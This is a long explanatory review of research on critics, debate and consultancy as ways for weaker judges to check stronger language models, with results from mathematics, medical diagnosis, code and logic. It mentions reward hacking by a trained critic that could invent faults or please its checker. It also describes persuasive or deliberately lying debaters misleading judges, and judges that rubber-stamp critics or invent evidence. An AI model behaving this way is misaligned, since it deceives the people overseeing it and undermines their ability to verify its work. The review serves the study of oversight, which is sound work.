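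### Critics for mathematical proofs

Since 2025, systems that write, criticise and revise proofs have produced some of the best results with critics. Proofs suit critics because one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid, and a critic can check each step separately.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a system from ready-made models for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school competition with six very hard problems. It works in a loop:

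1. The model writes a solution and makes one attempt to improve it.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, checks every step and lists the faults without correcting them.
3. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and deletes mistaken complaints.
4. The model revises its solution, and the checking starts again.

The critic's prompt separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a conclusion may be true but the proof does not establish it. The critic skips any steps that depend on a critical error. When it finds a gap, it assumes the unproven conclusion is true and checks the rest of the proof. The system accepts a solution only if it passes five checks.

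The system solved five of the six problems from 2025, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. When the same models each wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose their own best, they scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. Huang and Yang ran their loop repeatedly and did not give the two methods equal computation, so we can't attribute the whole gain to criticism.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for proofs. A critic rewarded for giving bad proofs low scores can earn that reward even when the faults it reports are invented. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and made the critic's reward depend on that verdict too. The checker's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Because the checker's ratings were also part of the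 reward, the critic may partly have learned to produce critiques that the checker rates highly, whether or not they are more accurate.

To solve a problem, the system writes 64 proofs and checks each one for faults 64 times. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passes all 64 checks. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

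A similar system from NVIDIA officially entered the 2026 IMO. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that it wrote 384 first attempts at each problem and accepted a proof only if 16 separate checks all gave it full marks. Otherwise it revised up to 16 of the best proofs, using up to eight critiques of each. It generated about 2.3 billion tokens and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal threshold. It earned full marks on four problems but only one point on each of the other two. Its critics had overrated the proofs for those two, and so did a separate panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards.

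Other systems attempt research problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia, which combines a generator, a critic and a reviser built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, and reports that it solved six of ten problems taken from mathematicians' unpublished work. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, in which several models work in parallel and share a store of intermediate results. A separate critic reviews each result. If the critic accepts a false one, every model that builds on it will be relying on an error. A formal proof checker, a program that verifies each step mechanically, would prevent this, but the proof must first be written in a language the program can read.

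### An assigned opponent

Some developers tell a model to oppose the current answer whether or not it has found a fault. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors who diagnose patients together. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of possible diseases. Dr. Challenger argues against the leading one, points to evidence that doesn't fit, and proposes tests that could rule it out. The other three choose tests, limit costs and check for consistency.

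The researchers tested the panel on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with a few sentences about the patient, and the system must ask questions and order tests to learn more. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly by itself and 81.9% as a panel, while the average cost of testing fell from $7,850 to $4,735. Only the drop in cost was statistically significant.

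These figures compare the whole panel with a model given a minimal prompt, so they do not measure Dr. Challenger's effect separately. The evidence for that role comes from Nori and colleagues' reading of individual cases, in which the panel often looked for evidence against its first idea, while o3 working alone seemed to stick with its own. In the case they describe in most detail, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer, and Dr. Hypothesis, not Dr. Challenger, first raised the possibility of a toxin.

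Later experiments that added or removed a similar role had mixed results. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) tested a system that diagnoses problems by gathering evidence, and removing its critique step lowered its score from 79.2 to 74.0 on 100 cases. The score of the best diagnosis it considered also fell, from 89.2 to 85.5, so the critique seems to have helped the system find good candidates as well as choose between them.

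In *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026), by contrast, adding a debate between an "Angel" and a "Devil" barely changed accuracy on 1,000 heart disease cases, which was 86.3% with the debate and 86.7% without it. Two measures of how well the written output matched a reference rose by 3.1 and 1.4 points, so such a debate might make a system look better to a reader without making it right more often. *HeartAgent* (2026), another system for heart disease, did benefit from reviewers. The share of cases with the right diagnosis among its top three fell by an average of 9.5% without the generalist examiner and 4.9% without the specialist reviewer.

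Assigning a model to oversight can also add false alarms. *DiscernBench* (2026) measured how often groups of models escalated cases unnecessarily in simulated institutions. Removing the member assigned to oversight cut the rate from 41.9% to 22.7% for a group built on Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 23.7% to 20.8% for one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The groups' overall scores stayed roughly the same.

### A critic that rewrites the answer

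*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced Critique, a feature of the company's tool for writing research reports. Critique uses models from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. One model plans the work, searches for sources and writes a draft. A model from another company then looks for weak sources, gaps and unsupported claims, and produces the final report.

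Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks, running each task five times and using GPT-5.2 as the grader. Critique scored higher than the single-model version of the tool by 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy.

The reviewer also rewrites the report, so these gains do not measure fault-finding alone. A capable model could broaden and reorganise a draft without noticing any errors, and the two largest gains are the ones rewriting would most easily produce. The gain in factual accuracy is better evidence that the reviewer corrects mistakes. But Microsoft reported no control in which a single model used the same extra computation to review and rewrite its own draft, so it is unclear how much the second company's model contributed.

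### A model as its own critic

Early attempts to have models correct themselves went badly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. The wrong options in the common-sense questions were often plausible, and asking the model to look for problems could push it towards one of them.

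Earlier studies had found large gains, but some had used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, which rules out false alarms. With the same help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Another study, on a constrained writing task, included useful instructions in the review prompt that were missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

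Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, check their own work without being told to. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of outputs from DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Much of this checking leaves the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that over 90% of their reflections confirmed the answer they already had, while usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers after first stating them and changed three right answers to wrong ones. It did correct some of the wrong answers when prompted to explain why it had failed and to consider alternatives.

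These models correct themselves more successfully while they are still working towards a first answer. *FoE* (2026) found that about two-thirds of their reactions to errors in the first solution were real corrections, but nearly all of those in the last solution only looked like corrections. Even so, a wrong first step usually led to a wrong final answer in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025).

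An extra round of self-review therefore adds little. Lu and colleagues compared how well 37 open models critiqued their own answers, answers from models in the same family and answers from other families. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, verifier gain was close to zero on their own answers and largest on those from other families. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at judging other families' answers. Gains were also larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, which is fairly small by current standards, so the effect may differ in the strongest models of 2026.

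A separate model is not always necessary. Huang and Yang's system and the final version of DeepSeekMath-V2 each used the same model to write and to check. Shao and colleagues had found that when an earlier version of DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote and assessed a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the trained critic easily found flaws. They then based about a quarter of the model's reward on how accurately it assessed its own proof. After this training, its proofs for 2024 IMO shortlist problems improved over successive rounds of revision, and the proofs it rated highest scored well above its average, though DeepSeek's own critic assigned the scores.

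## How a judge decides between the two sides

Debate is most useful when the judge is weaker than the debaters, because a judge that outperformed both could answer the question itself. The weaker judge might be a person who relies on an expert model, or a cheap model that checks an expensive one.

### Why a weaker judge might still choose correctly

A judge usually needs less skill to check one step than to produce a whole answer, as in the train example, and the opponent has a reason to find the step worth checking. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

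A judge may be weaker than the debaters because it lacks information or because it lacks ability, and it needs different help in each case. In a debate about a timetable, for example, a judge that hasn't seen the timetable lacks information, and the debaters can quote it, provided the judge can trust the quotations. If the judge has the timetable but makes mistakes when adding times that cross the hour, more quotations won't help. It needs an argument broken into steps small enough to follow.

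### Why researchers compare debate with consultancy

If a judge is right more often after a debate than before it, the opposition may have helped, or the judge may simply have benefited from hearing someone who knew more. Consultancy separates these explanations by letting the judge hear and question an unopposed expert. Michael and colleagues, who introduced this comparison, let the consultant write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge could read the same amount of argument in both conditions.

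They also made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. They wanted to imitate the worst outcome of training a model on human ratings, in which the raters can't tell true answers from false ones and the model merely learns to sound right. Under this rule,

judge's accuracy = ½ × (c + 1 − w)

where c is how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and w how often the judge accepts it when it is wrong. A judge who believes everything scores 50%. One who accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones scores 70%. If a more persuasive consultant raises those figures to 90% and 60%, accuracy falls to 65%, although the judge now accepts more right answers.

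AI assistants normally argue for the answer they would have given anyway, so in open consultancy the consultant chooses which answer to defend. A judge who always accepts that answer is right as often as the consultant is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. Comparing debate with open consultancy therefore measures what an opponent would add to ordinary chatbot use.

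A full test of debate compares it with a judge who hears no arguments as well as with consultancy. A consultant can mislead a judge who would have done better alone, so debate could beat consultancy without helping the judge.

### Judges who have not read the story

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories. As in the later training experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. The software highlighted these quotations to show they were genuine.

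After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability given to the right answer and t the number of times the judge chose to continue. Stopping immediately at 50% scores −1. A judge who continues twice and then gives the right answer 90% scores −0.25, but one who gives the wrong answer 90% scores −3.42. The rule makes false confidence expensive.

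Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 25. The debates were also about a third shorter. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted that evidence. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side left important evidence unused, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie.

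When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less of the story and repeated itself. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer, since judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

Within months, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better debates between models on the same kind of question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and the software kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo was also the model judge.

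| What the judge received | Model judge right | Human judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered well over half of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. Human judges knew fairly well when to trust their own verdicts. They were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of debates, and right in 94% of those. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

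### When the judge can see everything

In these experiments, the judge lacked information that the debaters had. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested judges that were less capable than the debaters. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

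Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Whether it beat a judge answering alone depended on the task. When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B did better after a debate, though all of them did better still when they could read the article. On the text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and both the weakest and the strongest judge did worse. Much of the benefit in the story experiments therefore probably came from debaters passing information to the judge. Kenton and colleagues also warn that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time.

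In 11 of 12 reviewed logic debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly, the judge itself had made a logical error, and the losing side had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge couldn't use the objection. Of 12 mistaken verdicts on questions about common misconceptions, six depended on an ambiguous question that the side defending the wrong answer had interpreted in its own favour.

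Kenton and colleagues then studied cases where a model argued for the answer it had chosen. Judges found a lone consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones. Whether this tradeoff raises overall accuracy depends on how often the first model is wrong, as with a critic's false alarms.

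### Code, logic and mathematics

Results from more recent models are clearer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges on code and logic problems that the judges could see in full. Their blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds mathematics problems.

In an earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges tended to endorse a plausible argument when both sides were wrong. Faulty test material accounted for some of this. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong programs after a debate. An audit then found problems in 646 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks. One task called for a series of dates that included both endpoints, but its hidden test required one date fewer, so correct programs failed. The later experiments excluded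 BigCodeBench.

They also changed the game. The critic may agree with the proposer, so neither side has to defend something it does not believe. A weaker judge, usually from the same model family, then rules on whether the answer is right. The researchers compared four formats:

1. Bare answer: the judge sees only the proposer's answer.
2. Consultancy: the proposer also argues for its answer, unopposed.
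3. One critique: the judge sees the answer and the critic's verdict, with reasons.
4. Full debate: both sides then make further speeches.

The logic problems were 120 coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the code problems were 976 programming contest tasks, and the mathematics came from three sets of olympiad-style questions. Two measures matter here. The first is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

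A judge that accepts everything scores 50% on balanced accuracy, however good the proposer is. Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average of two scores, one for how completely and precisely the judge identifies right answers and one for how completely and precisely it identifies wrong ones. The table shows the gain in points of balanced accuracy, with its 95% interval, and gives macro-F1 in the last four columns.

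| Task | Debater / judge | Gain of full debate over consultancy | Bare answer | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
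| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

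Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings, mostly because judges rejected more wrong answers. For example, when the Opus judge saw only the answer, it rejected a right answer on 21.0% of the puzzles and accepted a wrong one on 16.0%. A consultant's explanation helped it recognise right answers, cutting wrongful rejections to 2.5%, but also made wrong answers more convincing, raising wrongful acceptances to 27.7%. Adding a critic lowered these rates to 0.8% and 18.5%, reversing most of the rise in wrongful acceptances.

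The mathematics results look less impressive next to the bare-answer column. All three judges did worse after hearing a consultant than after seeing the answer alone. Debate only brought the gpt-oss judge back to its score with no arguments. Full debate beat the bare answer by a useful margin in four pairings, with gains of 5 to 19 points of macro-F1.

Rebuttals added little. In the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. On code, a full debate between the larger Qwen models used about 60,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 31,000 for a single critique.

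Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain debate's gains. Elasky and colleagues ran two independent consultants on the code problems, which left the larger Qwen judge's score about the same and lowered the smaller one's. A better judge removed most of debate's advantage. When they replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model on the same saved code debates, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score barely moved, from 0.833 to 0.837. When they also simplified the judging prompt, debate's lead shrank to 1.9 points, which could have been chance. A single critique still beat the bare answer by about 5 points.

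### Judges that copy the critic

The score stays near 0.84 whichever model judges, which suggests that the critic limits it. In the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. On code, the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen critics were no better than their judges, and debate had no effect. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible because a judge can't gain much from a critic that is no more accurate than the judge.

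A judge might agree with the critic because it checked the critic's objections or because it copied the critic's verdict. To tell these apart, Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies correctly, separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong. A judge that always copied would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 0.903 and 0.564 for gpt-oss, and 0.775 and 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pairing.

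Part of the fall is expected, because critics make mistakes on harder questions, which the judge would also find harder alone. The two models may also share blind spots. Even so, the paper concludes that much of the judging is probably "rubber stamping", although the prompts told judges to check the answer themselves.

The paper's own review of the transcripts is more favorable to some judges. Claude Opus read a sample of correct verdicts on code and found that the larger Qwen judge had done its own checking in 98% of them after a debate. gpt-oss had done so in 82% after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate, where it may have left the checking to the critic. No human cross-checked these ratings, and they cover only correct verdicts. The larger Qwen judge also had the largest drop in recall when the critic was wrong, so writing out a check evidently does not guarantee that a judge reaches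 its conclusion independently.

Two transcripts show how testing a new case can change a judge's verdict. In one problem, a program had to build a tree of *n* points in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. The program rejected any total below *n*, but the true minimum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge traced the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When a critic argued for the higher minimum, the judge made up its own case, with three points and a total of 3. It found that the tree would add up to 5 and rejected the program.

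In the other, a gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program handled zero with a special rule, but the program contained no such rule. The judge declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

A judge is worth the extra model call when it catches some of the critic's mistakes. Otherwise, the developer could use the critic's verdict directly. The developer can check in advance whether the judge helps by testing both on a few hundred questions with known answers.

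### Whether this counts as debate

A commenter on the blog post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that a critic free to agree is part of "a scaffolded grader" and not an adversary. The commenter argued that research on overseeing advanced models needs to test the adversarial case. The researchers accept that their game is not adversarial. They chose it because forcing a consultant to defend a wrong answer makes consultancy look artificially bad, and they hope to train models on both versions.

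The label matters little to someone who wants to filter a model's answers today. A critic that is allowed to agree raises fewer pointless objections than one that must always attack. But these experiments can't show whether a judge would keep favoring a right answer when an opponent tries hard to discredit it. The experiments by Khan, Kenton and their colleagues are more directly relevant to that question, because one side always had to argue for a wrong answer.

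The commenter also worried about macro-F1. A consultant makes a judge more inclined to agree, and macro-F1 is lower when verdicts are lopsided, even if the judge is only guessing. If half of all answers are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random gets about 0.40. Debate could therefore seem to improve judgement when it had only made the judge less inclined to agree.

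In reply, the paper calculates what random judges would score if they accepted answers as often as the real ones did. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, they would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a gap of about 1 point, compared with 14 for the real judges. The paper also recalculates the results with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. Any judge that ignores the question scores zero on average. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it supports the same five gains as the table. Plain accuracy rose less, by 7.6 points for that pairing on code, because most answers there were right and debate helped mainly with the wrong ones.

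This answers the statistical objection well, but it doesn't change the comparison with the bare answer, so much of the gain in mathematics is still due to bad consultants.

### Persuasion and evidence

A debater's persuasiveness is how often the judge picks its side, which anyone can measure without knowing the truth. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 versions of their debaters and gave each an Elo rating, the system chess uses to rank players. They rated each debater separately for arguing right and wrong answers. If A is the advantage in rating that a debater has when it holds the right answer, then in a match between two copies of that debater

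judge's expected accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

An advantage of 200 points gives 76% accuracy. If practice makes both sides equally more persuasive, the advantage A and the judge's accuracy stay the same. In the story debates, A grew as debaters became more persuasive, and judges became more accurate. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker trend across their tasks, and hardly any when the judge already had all the information.

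Model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments preferred longer arguments, even when they were weaker. The order of the two sides often influenced their decisions, and they sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. Strict word limits and judging every debate twice, with the sides swapped, reduced these effects. The debaters had also been trained to be honest and tended to concede when told to defend a wrong answer, so a model that lied willingly might persuade the same judges more often.

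Verified quotations gave judges evidence that a debater's rhetoric couldn't change. Khan and colleagues ran debates with arguments only, with quotations only, and with both. Judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. A verified quotation can still mislead if a debater leaves out the next line, but the opponent can quote that line.

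For code, the equivalent is to run the program. The judges in the Elasky experiments only read it, and plausible mistakes went uncaught on every side. One critic condemned a correct program because it forgot to update a counter while tracing the code by hand, and it repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the error. In another case, the proposer and critic both called a correct program correct, but the judge overruled them, citing a line as buggy when a line just above it prevented the bug. Running the program on the disputed input would have exposed both mistakes. Between 3.0% and 10.7% of the critics' verdicts on code were objections to correct programs, compared with at most 1.7% on the grid puzzles, where anyone can check an invented rule against the worked examples.

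When there is nothing to run or quote, the judge has to check the reasoning itself, and telling it to do so does not always work. Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or hurt their performance. In the imaginary bug case, the prompt had told the judge to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that such instructions encouraged it to make one up. Removing these instructions raised the larger Qwen pairing's consultancy score on code from 0.692 to 0.774. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse, and the judge more often returned verdicts the software couldn't read.

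### Questions with no answer to check against

People often have an opinion on a question before they judge it, but the judges of the science fiction debates did not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between models, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Debate helped both the mainstream and the sceptical judges, so it can help people who already hold opinions, at least when the claims have established answers.

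Even when a judge can check the final answer, it may not be able to check the reasoning behind it. In a trial debate on mathematics, a Qwen critic approved a solution that depended on an unproven claim about which sequence was best. The final number was right, so the verdict counted as a success, although nobody had checked that claim. The same verdict would have been of little use on a question where only the reasoning counts.

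Research proposals are an example of such questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge AI safety research proposals without a debate. Experienced researchers compared proposals in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues had no outcomes to check against, so a model's choice counts as correct if it matches the researchers' preference. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested in August 2026, matched them 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

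Part of that gap may reflect effort. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used few tokens and no web search. Another suggested letting several agents debate. But if the pattern from code and logic carried over, a critic that picks the better proposal 60% of the time would do little to help a judge who picks it 77% of the time. The critic might still point out a flaw that the researcher had missed, which an overall preference score would not show.

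Havránek and Iršová (2026) tested debate on a task of this kind in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, and their answer to the title's question is "Probably not". Their preregistered experiment covered 44 meta-analyses in economics, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. The researchers who wrote each one ranked three AI reports on it without knowing how each report was produced. They ranked the reports by how useful they seemed for improving the paper, so a correct but unwelcome criticism could have lowered a report's rank.

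## Groups of models that read one another's answers and revise

A group of models can also settle on an answer without a judge by reading one another's answers and revising their own. In the simplest version, no model is assigned to argue against the others, so any opposition comes from differences between their answers.

### The basic procedure

Du and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 that most later designs copy or modify:

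1. Several copies of a model answer the same question separately.
2. The software pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's next prompt.
3. Each copy writes an updated answer, using the others "as additional advice".
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, each time with the latest answers.
5. If the copies still differ at the end, a majority vote usually settles the answer.

Papers usually count the separate first answers as round one, so a two-round debate contains one revision.

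One example problem is to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy guessed the number of rubies and answered 225. The second calculated it and answered 595. After reading the second copy's answer, the first corrected its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 in the next round.

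Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and two rounds. They tested six tasks:

| Task | One copy | One copy reviewing its own answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (% right) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 81.8 |
| School maths (% right) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Choosing a good chess move (engine's score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 122.9 |
| Biographies of computer scientists (% of facts right) | 66.0 | 68.3 | 73.8 |
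| Exam questions from MMLU (% right) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 71.1 |
| Naming a legal chess move (% right) | 29.3 | 38.8 | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest on all six tests, but most of them had only 100 questions. The school maths scores have standard errors of about 4 points, and a plain vote without debate had already reached 81% on that test. ChatGPT graded the biographies against a list of known facts, so a false claim about something not on the list did not lower the score.

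In some debates, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still found the right one, which a vote among the first answers could not have done. In another debate, one of two copies found the right answer and then abandoned it. The copies had to work out how many toys a fifth factory worker makes per hour, and the right answer was 18. They first answered 22 and 2. After one revision, one copy answered 7 and the other answered 18. After the next, both divided 18 by five and agreed on 3.6.

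### Telling one side to disagree

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, noticed that a model reviewing its own work tends to stick with its first answer, even a wrong one. In their design, one debater answers, and a second is told "You disagree with the affirmative side's points" and must give its own answer with reasons. After each round, a judge ends the debate if it decides that the debaters have reached the right solution. Otherwise, the debate continues for up to three rounds, after which the judge picks an answer from the transcript.

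One test of debate used 200 trick questions. In one question, someone walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down at 3, so their average speed is 1.5 metres per second, not 2. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 26.0% of the questions right alone, 27.5% after reviewing its own answers, 29.5% by taking a vote among several answers and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 got 51.0% alone. A second test used Chinese sentences that are easy to translate too literally. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both translated a sentence about destroying an enemy division as eating it. On sentences with ambiguous words, professional translators rated GPT-3.5's work 3.14 out of 5 without debate and 3.78 with it. They rated GPT-4's work 3.41 without debate.

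When the obvious answer to a task is usually wrong, telling the second debater to disagree with the first gives it an advantage. In 200 debates on such tasks between copies of GPT-4, the GPT-4 judge chose the second debater's answer 124 times and the first's 67 times. On questions where the first answer is usually right, the same instruction would often make the second debater argue for a wrong answer.

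Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the prompt demanded disagreement. The default prompt told debaters that they need not fully agree, since the aim was to find the correct answer. Translations were worse when the prompt encouraged agreement, but a prompt that required disagreement on every point did not give the best results either. Under that prompt the debaters disagreed 98.8% of the time, and Liang and colleagues suspect that they were arguing to win.

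Du and colleagues, who did not assign sides, found that copies of a model were generally too agreeable. Prompts that made the copies rely more on their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. However, a critical tone does not reliably help. In *Voting or Consensus?*, prompting models to criticise earlier answers and propose new ones made their answers more varied but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

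### Who reads whom

When every model reads every answer, no model is assigned to check a particular one. To fix this, *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before each revision in which every model sends each of the others a message about the recipient's answer. The message can support the answer, point out an error, fill a gap or ask a question, and the recipient can ignore it.

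They ran four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, for five rounds. They also tested two controls with the same number of extra model calls, to check whether any extra text would help as much. In one, the models wrote general notes about the group's answers, which the software distributed at random. In the other, each model criticised its own answer three times. The table shows the average accuracy of the individual models after the last round.

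| Method | AIME (competition maths) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 23.1% | 52.8% | 77.2% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| With general notes | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| With self-criticism | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| With one-to-one advice | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

Addressed advice did best on all three tests, though luck may account for part of the differences because each method started from its own set of first answers. The advice also raises the number of model calls in a five-round debate from 20 to 68, because the four models write 12 messages before each revision.

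Bao and colleagues also measured how selectively the models revised, by dividing the rate at which they corrected wrong answers by the rate at which they abandoned right ones. On AIME, this ratio was 0.85 in ordinary debate and 1.96 with the advice. A ratio of 0.85 means that a model is more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, but ordinary debate still raised accuracy because most of the initial answers were wrong. The same ratio would lower accuracy on easier questions, where more of the initial answers are right.

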